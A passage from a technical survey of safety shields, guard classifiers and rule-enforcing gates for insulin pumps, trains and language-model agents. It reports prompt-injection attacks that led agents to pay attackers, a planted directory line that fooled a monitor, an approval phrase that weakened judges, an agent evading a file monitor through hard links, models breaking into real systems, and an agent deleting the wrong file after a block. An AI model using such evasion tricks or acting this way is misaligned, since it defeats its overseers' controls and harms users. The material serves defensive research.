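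The predictions extend two hours ahead because insulin acts slowly and several modest doses can add up to a dangerous one. As in adaptive shielding, the predictor combines basis functions with weights fitted to the patient's recent readings. The shield lowers the probability of a risky action but doesn't rule it out.

With CPO and PPO-Lag, two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased time in range most for type 2 patients with a pump. The increase was 13.5 percentage points with CPO, to 95%, and 14 points with PPO-Lag, to 93%. Both algorithms gained 5 to 8 points in type 1 diabetes and about 5 points in type 2 without a pump.

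Kwon and colleagues also tried a shield with fixed rules and no predictions, similar to the safety features of commercial pumps. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, requires food when glucose is below 70, and requires insulin when glucose is above 250 unless enough insulin is already active. The table shows the results for new type 1 patients.

| Algorithm and shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
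|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, no shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lag, no shield | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lag, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lag, predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

Kwon and colleagues conclude that fixed rules fail because they exchange one danger for another. Their overall risk score supports this, since it worsened under the fixed rules for both algorithms. But the fixed rules left fewer lows than the predictive shield did, so a team whose envelope treats low glucose as the hard limit could reasonably prefer them.

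The pause between 60 and 80 mg/dL is the design's most questionable feature. Near the lower limit, small prediction errors made the shield overreact and recommend food repeatedly, a form of chatter. A latch would keep the fallback in control, but this shield returns control to the learned controller, even though a patient below 70 is already hypoglycaemic. The simulator limits the harm by rejecting any insulin when glucose is below 70, but between 60 and 70 the learned controller decides whether to recommend food.

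The safety margin is also too small for many patients. The shield acts on predictions below 80 to keep glucose above 70, which allows for an error of 10 mg/dL. Kwon and colleagues prove that this works with probability 1 − α if the predictor overestimates by more than 10 with probability at most α. They chose 10 because it was about twice the typical error on their evaluation data. But on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1, and exceeded 10 in five of the nine groups. Fitting the weights to each patient reduced these errors by only 1 to 10%. The theorem therefore gives little assurance for those five groups, and the measured improvement is better evidence. A separate conformal margin for each group would be larger and would probably restrict the controller more.

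All the patients were simulated, and in the main tests they followed every recommendation the simulator accepted. When they followed only half, time in range with the shield fell for all eight algorithms, although it was still 2 to 5 points higher than without the shield. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or sudden stress could invalidate the forecasts.

### Proofs that allow more as the system learns

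The methods so far tune a margin or fit a model, and their guarantees hold only on average or depend on errors that nobody has bounded. Feng, Zhu and colleagues, whose proof about the stopping train appeared earlier, instead include the uncertainty in the proof. Their safety model treats the system's current knowledge as a parameter, and the proof covers every value of it. The designer also writes rules for how measurements may update that knowledge, and the framework ensures that the updates are statistically sound.

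Suppose the railway knows only that the train can brake at 0.8 m/s² or more. At 30 metres per second, with the same acceleration and control interval as before, the shield allows the train to accelerate only if at least 612 metres remain. Measurements taken as the train brakes at stations may justify raising the 0.8 m/s² bound.

| Braking the train can rely on | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|
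| 0.8 m/s² | 612 m |
| 0.9 m/s² | 547 m |
| 1 m/s² | 495 m |

The train is safe from the first trip because the shield starts with the worst case and relaxes only when evidence supports it, whereas an adaptive conformal margin can start too small and grow only after errors. Engineers also don't have to repeat the proof when the bound changes, and they can read the bound at any time, unlike the weights of a neural predictor.

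Measurements are noisy, so an overly favorable reading could raise the bound too far. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated probability, and the designer has to divide the permitted risk among all the updates, as Goodall's method divides it among steps. Each update's share is small, so each update requires many readings or a cautious increase in the bound.

The starting bound still has to be right. If ice reduces the braking to 0.5 m/s², a shield that starts at 0.8 is unsafe before it has measured anything. A measurement can also become outdated. If the shield measured 1 m/s² on dry rails and kept that value in rain, the train could overrun its stopping point. For any quantity that can worsen, the model must include how quickly it can worsen, and the shield must lower its bound at that rate between measurements. A train that has not braked for an hour might then have to go back to using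 612 metres.

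## Screening a language model's text against a written policy

The limits on cars, trains and insulin pumps are numerical, but many limits on a language model, such as "Do not help anyone harass a colleague", depend on what a text means. A program that searches for forbidden words would block a victim asking for advice and pass a politely worded threat. Developers therefore use a second neural network, called a guard model or guard, to judge the text.

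A text guardrail uses a classifier to score a text against a list of what is forbidden. It passes the text if the score S is at most a threshold τ and blocks it otherwise. The text may be the user's request, the model's reply or both. Checking the request can stop harm before the model writes anything, while checking the reply can catch a harmful answer to a request that looked innocent. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines two error probabilities, the chance that a harmful text passes (the miss rate) and the chance that a harmless one is blocked (the false-block rate). It also counts the delay that each check adds.

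### Fixed categories, written policies and dialogue scripts

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, set the pattern for guards with fixed categories. Its developers further trained a language model on examples labelled with a set list of harms. These guards are fast, but Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) point out in *LPG* that adding a rule means retraining the guard. A recruitment chatbot has to avoid discrimination in hiring and a financial adviser has to give the disclaimers its regulator requires, and no general list of harms covers both.

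Newer guards take the operator's written policy as part of their input, so the operator can change a rule by editing a sentence. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the operator supplies the policy as the system message, and the model's reply ends in either "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". If a guard gives no score to adjust, the operator sets its strictness through the policy's definitions and examples.

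OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the guard judged each text under several policies at once and had to get all of them right. The larger version did so for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking, a general model. Accuracy on a single policy would be higher. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, 46% overall would mean about 86% on each.

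According to OpenAI, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform a guard that works from the policy alone, and the guard's reasoning takes time and computing power. In its own similar system, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which texts need the slower check, and sometimes runs that check in the background while the user carries on.

More recent designs try to cut the delay or make the verdict easier to audit. *AdaGuard* (2026) gives every rule an identifier and lists the rules that the text broke in its verdict. It also keeps the trusted policy separate from the text under review, which makes it harder for a user to insert a rule. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first searches an editable tree of policies for the one that applies, then classifies the text under it. Its accuracy over 7,033 cases was 93.7%, and the two stages together took 240 milliseconds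 on average. The search found the right place in the tree 93.1% of the time. When the search fails, the guard may classify the text under the wrong policy.

Dialogue rules are a third option. In NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Guardrails, a developer writes sample phrasings of a topic and a script for what the chatbot does next. If someone asks a pharmacy's chatbot about doses, for instance, it gives a fixed reply and offers a pharmacist's number. Anyone can read the script, and the software follows it exactly. But a language model typically has to recognise that the message is about doses, so an unusual phrasing can bypass the script. Dialogue rules suit a narrow assistant better than a general one, because the developer of a narrow assistant can list most of the topics in advance.

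### Choosing the threshold

Most of a guard's blocks can be mistaken even when its error rates are low, if harmful requests are rare. Suppose a guard catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, it blocks 95 of them and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about two in three blocks are mistaken.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistaken |
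|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 950 | 180 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 198 | 68% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 200 | 95% |

In many test sets, about half the texts are harmful, as in the table's top row. A published precision, the share of blocks that are correct, is therefore a poor guide for a service where harm is rare. The miss rate and false-block rate carry over better, provided the service's texts are similar to those in the test set.

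Raising the threshold reduces mistaken blocks but increases misses. Suppose a higher threshold catches 80% of harmful requests and blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. The guard then blocks 80 harmful requests and about 50 harmless ones, which means about 150 fewer mistaken blocks than at the original setting but 15 more misses. The change is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about ten times as bad as a mistaken block. That may be true of crude jokes but not of instructions for making a weapon, so each category of harm needs its own threshold.

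Kumar and colleagues, who work for a company that sells guardrails, argue that any reduction in missed harm must reduce usefulness or convenience. This is true for one guard with one score, where moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. But switching to a better classifier can reduce both.

Measured error rates can be far higher than those in the example. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open guards on 13 collections of texts. On average, the guards missed 46 to 59% of the harmful texts and blocked 6 to 10% of the harmless ones. The newest of the three, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 49% and blocked 6%. At those rates, 10,000 requests with 1% harmful would produce 51 correct blocks and 594 mistaken ones. Most of the collections consist of deliberate attacks, including instructions hidden inside documents, which some guards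 may not have been designed to catch. The figures are therefore a poor guide to error rates on ordinary traffic, though they give a reasonable indication of the risk from users who try to get past the guard.

An operator can also set two thresholds and send the cases between them to a person or a slower model. Faulkner and colleagues trained separate models to predict which of a guard's decisions were wrong. Using the best of these models for each guard, an operator could accept 24 to 36% of decisions with an error rate of at most 10%. The other 64 to 76% would need another check, which is a lot of work for a busy service.

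### When the inputs change

Developers trained many guards on single requests or short chats. An agent's record is longer and also contains tool calls, tool results and the agent's own notes. A harmful step may come in the middle of the record, followed by a polite and harmless final message.

*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested guards on such records. Its test set, ATBench, has 500 records, half safe and half unsafe, with an average of about nine turns. A record counts as unsafe if the agent does anything unsafe at any point. If the agent notices a trap and refuses, the record counts as safe.

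| Model | Unsafe records it flagged | Share of its flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3Guard | 10.8% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 16.4% | 100% |
| ShieldAgent | 58.4% | 90.1% |
| PolyGuard | 87.6% | 68.7% |
| AgentDoG, best version | 95.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.2, a general model | 97.6% | 84.7% |

Llama Guard 3 never raised a false alarm but missed 93% of the unsafe records. *AgentDoG* attributes results like this to guards overlooking unsafe steps in the middle of a record, and suggests that a mismatch with their training data contributes. Besides length and format, the change in what counts as "unsafe" probably matters too. ATBench counts spending money without confirmation and wasting a large amount of computing time as unsafe, and a list of harmful topics may not include either. On R-Judge, an older set with shorter records and a narrower range of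 risks, Llama Guard 3 caught 46% of the unsafe records.

AgentDoG had an advantage on ATBench because the same procedure generated both the benchmark and AgentDoG's training records, though with different tools. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) also tested it on ATBench in *UNIGUARD*. They report F1, which combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. AgentDoG's F1 was 71, compared with 93 in its developers' own test. But GPT-5.2 fell by a similar amount, from 91 to 67, so the gap probably reflects how the two groups ran the test. Llama Guard 3 scored below 13 in both tests, so the evidence that chat guards fail on these records is much firmer than any single score.

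A guard with no false alarms and very few catches may just have the wrong threshold for the new inputs. Lowering the threshold can help only if the score still separates safe records from unsafe ones, and Pham and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does. They compared each guard's stated confidence with how often it was right. For every public guard they tested, the two differed by more than 30 percentage points on average for at least one unfamiliar kind of input. An operator who moves a guard from chats to agent records therefore needs labelled agent records to set the threshold again.

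Training a guard on several formats can recover much of the lost performance. Pham and colleagues took 1,000 safety cases and had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation, as a single agent's record and as a record of several agents working together. Training on these versions alongside the originals raised a small guard's F1 on ATBench from 10 to 66 and barely changed its scores on ordinary requests and replies. The rewritten records are synthetic, so they may be tidier than real ones.

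### When the policy changes

The rule can also change while the inputs stay the same. A hospital's teaching site may allow a photograph that a children's site must block. This is like the change from a dry road to a wet one, where the car's observation is the same but the correct action differs. Unlike the car, the guard receives a description of the change.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, which tests whether a guard follows the policy it is given. The test uses images rather than text, but the guards receive the rules in writing. It combines 265 images and 28 policies into 2,000 cases, and nearly every image is acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. Besides ordinary accuracy, the paper reports a paired score, which gives credit only if the guard is right on both of two cases with the same image and opposite correct answers.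 A guard that chose at random between allowing and blocking would make the right choice in both cases for about 25% of pairs. A guard that ignored the policy and gave the same image the same answer each time would score zero.

| Model | Accuracy | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL (7B) | 51.6% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
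| PolicyShiftGuard (7B) | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| People | 89.0% | – |

All the specialised guards from other developers scored below the coin toss. They mostly gave the same answer whichever rule was in force, so editing the policy would have changed little. PolicyShiftGuard did better because it was trained on matched pairs, with a penalty whenever its score for "unsafe" was not clearly higher under the blocking rule than under the permissive one. With the same extra examples but no penalty, its F1 was 59 instead of 77. On policies left out of its training, however, its accuracy was 69.9%, below Gemini's 78.3%. An operator with unusual rules might be better off with a general model, if the service can tolerate a delay of several seconds.

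Li and colleagues found the same weakness in guards for text. They took cases that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard, a guard built for user-written policies, changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned step by step first. Reordering the rules, which should not affect the verdict, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. Li and colleagues conclude that DynaGuard's specialised training had weakened its ability to follow the policy it was given. They used the deletion test to help argue for their own guard, but any operator can repeat it by removing a rule from the policy.

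### Can people trust the policy and the stated reasons?

People can read a written policy to see what the guard should block, and can relate its rules to hazards. But a neural network interprets the policy in each case, and the deletion test shows that its decisions can depend on something other than the written rules, so reading the policy isn't enough to predict what the guard will block.

Engineers could use a model of the dynamics and a proof to show that the filter enforces the stated 30-metre limit on aircraft in formation. The only evidence that a text guard enforces its written policy is test results, which hold for inputs and policies like those tested.

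Some guards write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *ConsisGuard* that the reasons and the verdict can contradict each other. A guard may describe a serious harm and then pass the text, or find nothing wrong and block it. They reduced both failures by training on examples whose reasons applied the policy correctly and led to the verdict. When the reasons and verdict are logged, a second program can check them for contradictions.

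Even when a guard's stated reasons are consistent, they may have played no part in its decision. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that developers of reasoning guards generally don't test for this. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy it was asked to apply. Another guard, LR-GUARD, reasons internally and reconstructs a written explanation only on request. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), one person checked 100 of these explanations. The explanations generally agreed with the verdicts, but the check couldn't establish that they had caused them.

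*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed details of a scenario and compared general models' decisions with their explanations. The models didn't mention some changes that strongly affected their decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned an increased probability in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Mentioning a change that didn't alter the decision isn't in itself dishonest, since a higher probability may still be too low to matter, but a reviewer can't tell from the explanation which facts were decisive.

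A better check is to test a prediction that follows from the stated reason. If the guard cites rule 4, deleting rule 4 should reverse the verdict, unless the text also breaks another rule. Until a guard passes such tests, its citation is useful mainly for showing a human reviewer where to look.

Longer reasoning has mixed effects on accuracy. It helped Qwen3-4B in the deletion test, but in Song and colleagues' experiments, a version of PolicyShiftGuard trained to reason at length had an F1 of 65, while the version that gave only a short verdict had an F1 of 77. Reasoning can also make screening much slower, as with one general model that took 20 seconds per image with reasoning and less than a tenth of a second without it.

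### Why use them at all

Because of these weaknesses, rules that code can express are better written in code. A cap on an agent's spending, for example, belongs in a rule on its tool calls. But no list of words can separate a nurse's question about a fatal dose from a poisoner's, or a news report about extremists from their propaganda. Kuamr and colleagues note that medical and legal discussions often use the same words as harmful requests. A guard that considers context can sometimes tell them apart. People aren't a perfect standard either, since they were wrong in about one in nine cases on PolicyShiftBench.

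Without a guard, there is usually no check at all, because nobody can read millions of conversations as they happen. A guard that stops only half of the attacks is therefore still useful, as long as its mistaken blocks are tolerable and refusing is safe. Refusing may not be safe for an agent in the middle of a task.

Song and colleagues' method of labelling their images suggests a way to make more of the decision readable. They asked three models only factual questions, such as whether an image contained a real weapon or had a medical context. The models agreed unanimously on 97.5% of the answers, and a majority vote settled the rest. A short program then applied each policy to the answers. A guardrail could work the same way, with networks establishing the facts and code applying the rule. It would still make mistakes about the facts, and it would need a new question whenever a policy depended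 on a fact the existing questions didn't cover. But a reviewer could see which answer led to a block, and editing the rule would change the decision in every case where the recorded facts called for it.

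## Enforcing rules on a language-model agent's actions

A company that lets an agent pay its bills might set the rule "send no more than $1,000 to any recipient per day". It can put that rule in the agent's prompt, or it can place a gate between the agent and the bank that totals the payments and refuses any that would exceed the limit. The prompt only influences what the model proposes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes incidents in which a limit existed only in the instructions. Testers told Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. Blocking the connection would have kept the models out of those systems regardless of the prompt.

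### A daily payment limit, step by step

The gate can't judge a transfer on its own, because $600 may be acceptable at nine in the morning and too much a minute later. It has to keep a running total for each recipient and date. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theory of what such gates can do, uses this kind of rule as an example. Before each transfer, the gate checks that

spent(recipient, day) + amount ≤ 1,000

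The code has to settle several things that the sentence leaves open. "Recipient" should mean an account number, because an agent can spell one supplier's name in two ways. The date must come from a clock that the agent can't set. Amounts must be positive, or a transfer of −$500 would let the agent send another $500. "Per day" could mean a calendar day, which allows $1,000 just before midnight and another $1,000 just after. It could also mean any 24-hour period, which requires the gate to store the time of each payment.

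The total must also include payments whose outcome is unknown. Suppose the bank's server stops responding after the agent sends $600. If the gate counted only confirmed payments, the agent could try again and send $1,200 in all. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that reserves the quota before a call runs and keeps it reserved while the outcome is unknown. The table applies this to one account.

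| Time | Proposed transfer | Already counted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | $600 | $0 | Allow, and reserve $600 |
| 9:01 | $600 again, because the bank has not answered | $600 | Block, because the total would be $1,200 |
| 11:00 | $400 | $600 | Allow, which brings the total to $1,000 |

When a payment is blocked, the agent needs a reply it can use, such as "Blocked: no more than $1,000 to any recipient per day. $400 remains for this account today. This second payment was not made." Without the last sentence, the agent might tell its user that it had paid twice. Sankar and colleagues tested five models on customer-service tasks, comparing a bare refusal with one that names the broken rule and gives a hint. With the rule and hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of refused actions that agents later completed properly rose from 34 to 48.

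The gate could also cut the payment to $400 itself. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a permitted version of a refused call and proves that the rules allow it. In replayed runs, it found one for 88 of the 252 calls refused because of an argument's value. The designer has to specify which changes would still serve the user, since a supplier owed $600 may not accept $400.

Even a perfect gate enforces only the rule it was given. This rule would allow $1,000 to each of fifty new accounts, and it does not distinguish a thief's account from any other. Deciding who may receive money takes a separate rule.

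### NOMOS: rules that keep their policy sentence

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to turn a whole policy document into rules for a gate. Each rule has an identifier, a type, a list of the tools it covers, a condition, and the policy sentence it enforces. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a ban on using the tool that changes a reservation's flights when the cabin is basic economy. A reviewer can compare each rule with its policy sentence, and when the gate blocks a call, the agent receives the rule's identifier and that sentence.

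The model can only choose from a fixed vocabulary of 34 conditions for three customer-service domains. People have written code to evaluate each condition and listed the tools that can satisfy it and the arguments it reads. If the vocabulary has no condition for a daily total, someone has to program one before any rule can use it. The conditions use only tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy one by claiming that the user has approved.

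A ban blocks a call while its condition is true, so the call goes through if the gate lacks the relevant fact. A precondition blocks the call until its condition is true, so a missing fact stops the call. Preconditions are therefore safer for matters such as consent.

Many of the rules the model first wrote could not have worked. It turned an instruction to authenticate customers at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the customer was authenticated. Simple checks against the list of tools caught such errors, repairing or rejecting 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a shop. When Yu and colleagues turned all the checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

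These checks don't catch a rule that runs but misstates the policy. One policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model wrote a rule that banned requesting payment for overdue bills. Replaying the rule over recorded runs exposed the error, because the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. Another error remained in the final rules, where the ban on modifying basic economy flights also blocked cabin upgrades, which the airline's policy allows.

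Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers, and counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules. On the airline tasks, the share of changes that broke a rule fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of the policy, under which each "yes" from a customer covers only one change. If one "yes" may cover a whole batch of announced changes, that figure is 36.8%.

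With the gate, the agent made a third as many changes but completed 47.6% of the airline tasks, up from 39.2%. That gain for a single attempt is within the range of chance, but the gains in tasks completed two, three or four times in a row are outside it. Forbidden changes usually corrupt the final state that the benchmark checks, so preventing them can allow the task to succeed. On the shop tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% and task success barely changed. The compiler extracted no rules from some sections of each policy, and the gate cannot enforce a sentence that has no rule.

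They also used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so they wrote their own. Their banking rules allow payments only to recipients that the user named or that appear in the account's history. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of runs without the gate and in none with it. But in 8 of 288 runs with the gate, the agent followed hidden instructions to pay someone already in the history. A second model made four such payments of $10,000 each, all of which a $1,000 daily limit would have blocked.

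Even without an attack, the rules lowered the agent's success rate from 79.2% to 70.8% on banking tasks and from 90.5% to 14.3% on tasks in the chat program Slack. Slack users often ask an agent to open a link or post in a channel that they haven't named, and the rules can't distinguish such a link from an attacker's.

### LEANGUARD and Tether: proofs in Lean

Sankar and colleagues write their rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. A call must have a permit, meet every applicable requirement, and match no prohibition. If the data for a rule are missing, the gate blocks the call. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to have looked up an order before changing it.

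They proved that the gate allows a call only when the formal rules allow it, regardless of what happened earlier. As with the proof about the stopping train, people still have to check that the formal rules match what was intended. In this case, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The proof also assumes that the gate receives accurate facts and that every consequential call passes through it.

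In the τ²-bench tests, no forbidden call took effect with the gate in place, as the proof implies. Without the gate, at least 33 forbidden calls changed something, in 28 of about 1,390 runs. Task success was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% when refusals came with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 68.9% when refusals came without one.

Results on a second benchmark, DTap, show that a gate can easily look effective if only attacks are counted. The gate cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agent had read-only permission, so success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom part of the benchmark is better evidence because its harmless tasks rarely require the agent to change anything. Success on those tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

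A gate on a payment tool is little use if the agent can also run its own programs, since a short script could contact the bank directly. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks a command's effects instead of its text. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds any network request. It records what the command reads, writes and tries to send, and applies the changes only if the rules allow them.

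Tether also attaches a sensitivity label to each file and updates the labels as data move. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential server list into the same file, and then repeats the upload. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because the copy made the report confidential. When Tether cannot determine whether data moved, it treats the data as moved, which causes some false alarms. For example, a search through every file on the machine counts as reading the secret ones.

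Sistla and colleagues used Lean to prove seven properties of their rules, such as that secret data never reach an outside host. The proofs concern simplified actions like "copy" and "upload", so they apply to a real computer only if Tether correctly translates its low-level activity into those actions. Testing exposed gaps in that translation. An early version didn't follow hard links, which give one file a second name, and an agent instructed to evade the monitor succeeded in 40% of attempts. After two rounds of repairs, the agent succeeded in none.

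On recorded runs of coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. A language-model monitor, Claude Code's Auto Mode, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. The comparison favours Tether because it includes only attacks that Tether can model. Tether can't follow data through a database or a background process, so it has to block such activity altogether, and it can't detect malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Its developers also refined the rules on benchmark runs, so false alarms would probably be more common elsewhere.

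### Automatic translation into Cedar

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, used a language model to translate a written policy into Cedar, an Amazon Web Services language for stating who may do what. Cedar's own tools checked each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, and a second model judged whether the draft matched the written policy. The first model then used both sets of results to revise its draft.

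They used an 88-rule policy for an agent that works with medical records. The automatic translation covered more of those rules than the 23 an earlier team had coded by hand. Four of the policy's eight sections still produced no Cedar rules, because they concern matters such as how the agent presents itself and frames clinical reasoning.

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. To enforce the daily payment limit, other software would have to add up the day's payments and give Cedar the total to compare with the limit. In the medical system, ordinary code works out whether the user has confirmed a change or the agent has switched patients, and Cedar's checks can't detect mistakes in that code.

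Mondl and colleagues found that the rules would have blocked 57.7% of 300 ordinary recorded runs with a standard set of tools, and 79 of the 84 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. A gate that refused every change would have blocked all 84, so these numbers are weak evidence of the rules' quality. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the user's confirmation, which the recorded agents had apparently not obtained. Mondl and colleagues did not test whether an agent could still finish its work under the rules.

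| System and test | What people still write | Harm | Harmless work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, live airline tasks | Conditions and the code behind them | Rule-breaking changes: 66.3% to 2.6% | Success: 39.2% to 47.6% |
| NOMOS, live Slack tasks | The same, plus the policy | Successful attacks: 70.5% to 0% | Success: 90.5% to 14.3% |
| LEANGUARD, live customer service | Corrections to each rule, and code that supplies facts | Forbidden changes: at least 33 to none | Success: 72.7% to 70.9% |
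| LEANGUARD, live DTap attacks | The same, plus a description of each tool's effects | Successful direct attacks: 57.9% to 5.9% | Success: 53.1% to 12.5% |
| Tether, recorded coding runs | File labels and permitted hosts for each task | Blocked 344 of 344 attacks it can model | Blocked 4.7% of runs |
| Cedar translation, recorded medical runs | Code that tracks the session | Blocked 57.7% of ordinary runs | Not tested |

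### Which rules a gate can enforce

Ray considers gates that block every violation and never interfere with an agent that follows the rules. If such a gate has reliable answers to the factual questions a rule depends on, it can enforce the rule only when every violation shows in a finite record and the gate can track the information needed to recognise one. Such rules are called safety properties, and logical shields enforce them too. The $1,000 daily limit is an example, because the gate can refuse the specific payment that would take the total past the limit.

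The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" does not qualify, because a missing confirmation may still arrive, so no finite record proves a violation. The gate also has to allow or refuse each payment before the outcome is known. If it allows the payment, the money is gone even if no confirmation ever comes, and if it refuses, it may block an agent that would have obtained one.

A deadline would make violations visible, but a gate can't force anyone to confirm a payment by Friday. The practical solution is to rewrite the rule to specify an action the gate can refuse, such as "no payment before its confirmation" or "no new payment while an earlier one has gone unconfirmed for more than a day".

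Engineers may also want to check a set of rules before using it, for example to see whether it can ever block anything. Ray proves that a program can always answer this question for a class of rules that includes daily limits, where totals only rise. The proof doesn't extend to totals that can fall, for example when the bank issues a refund. If rules can use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero, no program can answer the question for every set of rules.

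Enforcing rules that depend on meaning is prone to the same errors as guard classifiers. For "never email personal data to anyone outside the approved list", code can check the recipient against the list, but a fallible judge has to decide whether the message contains personal data. Ray tested 23 language models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals. With a conformal threshold meant to miss at most 10% of the attacks, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

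With a target miss rate of 5%, the method made every judge block everything because the sample was too small. Ray set each threshold on half the data, which contained only 17 or 18 attacks, and a 5% target requires at least 19. In a separate test, adding a short phrase that claimed an administrator's approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges.

### What the agent does after a block

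Blocking one action can lead an agent to try another. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate blocked the deletion. The agent then deleted file 1. The gate allowed this because the number 1 appeared in the user's request, though only as an item number in a list.

Ray gives an example of why recordings made without a gate can't predict how an agent will respond to being blocked. Two agents behave identically until a gate blocks an action, and then one stops while the other tries a different forbidden action. Their recordings without a gate are the same, so nobody can use them to tell which agent needs further blocking.

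Ray ran an agent on 949 AgentDojo attack cases, first without a gate and then with each of two gates whose judges were language models of different sizes.

| | No gate | Gate with the 3B judge | Gate with the 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Calls blocked | – | 78% | 12% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

In a separate set of 389 matched cases, the 7B gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 22 others succeeded only with the gate. The 3B gate prevented 34, and 5 others succeeded only with it. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, which could be measured by repeating the runs without a gate. Replaying the ungated recordings could not have revealed the 22 new successes, because the recordings contain only what the agent did without a gate. Likewise, the figures for Tether and the Cedar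 rules show which recorded actions they would have stopped, but not how an agent would have behaved afterwards.

### What the record has to contain

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, October 2026) replayed existing benchmark runs through MonPoly, an established program for checking rules about the order and timing of events. Even as a test of detection, a replay is limited to what was recorded. The paper's five general rules required earlier approval for each kind of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. They flagged 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, a collection of attacks spread over several harmless-looking steps, and 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs.

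These rules were meant to check each run's history, but AgentDojo runs have no relevant history because the user sends only one message and never gets a chance to approve anything. Every risky action therefore broke a rule, and a list of risky tool names would have given the same result. Some other agent records do contain this history. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, users send about seven messages per run, and 52.5% of runs contain an approval before the agent makes a change.

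The rules became more precise when the records contained useful history. On banking tasks, a rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44% of harmless runs. Flagging only transfers to accounts missing from earlier records reduced these figures to 70% and 24%, although there were only 25 harmless runs.

An attacker can exploit that history too. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line, formatted like a directory entry, that named the attacker's account. In 94% of the 403 runs that the rule had flagged, the account now counted as known and the warning disappeared. They fixed this by counting an account as known only if it came from a lookup that the agent itself had made. The planted line then never worked, and the other results stayed the same, so the two versions of the rule can be distinguished only in a test that includes an attacker.

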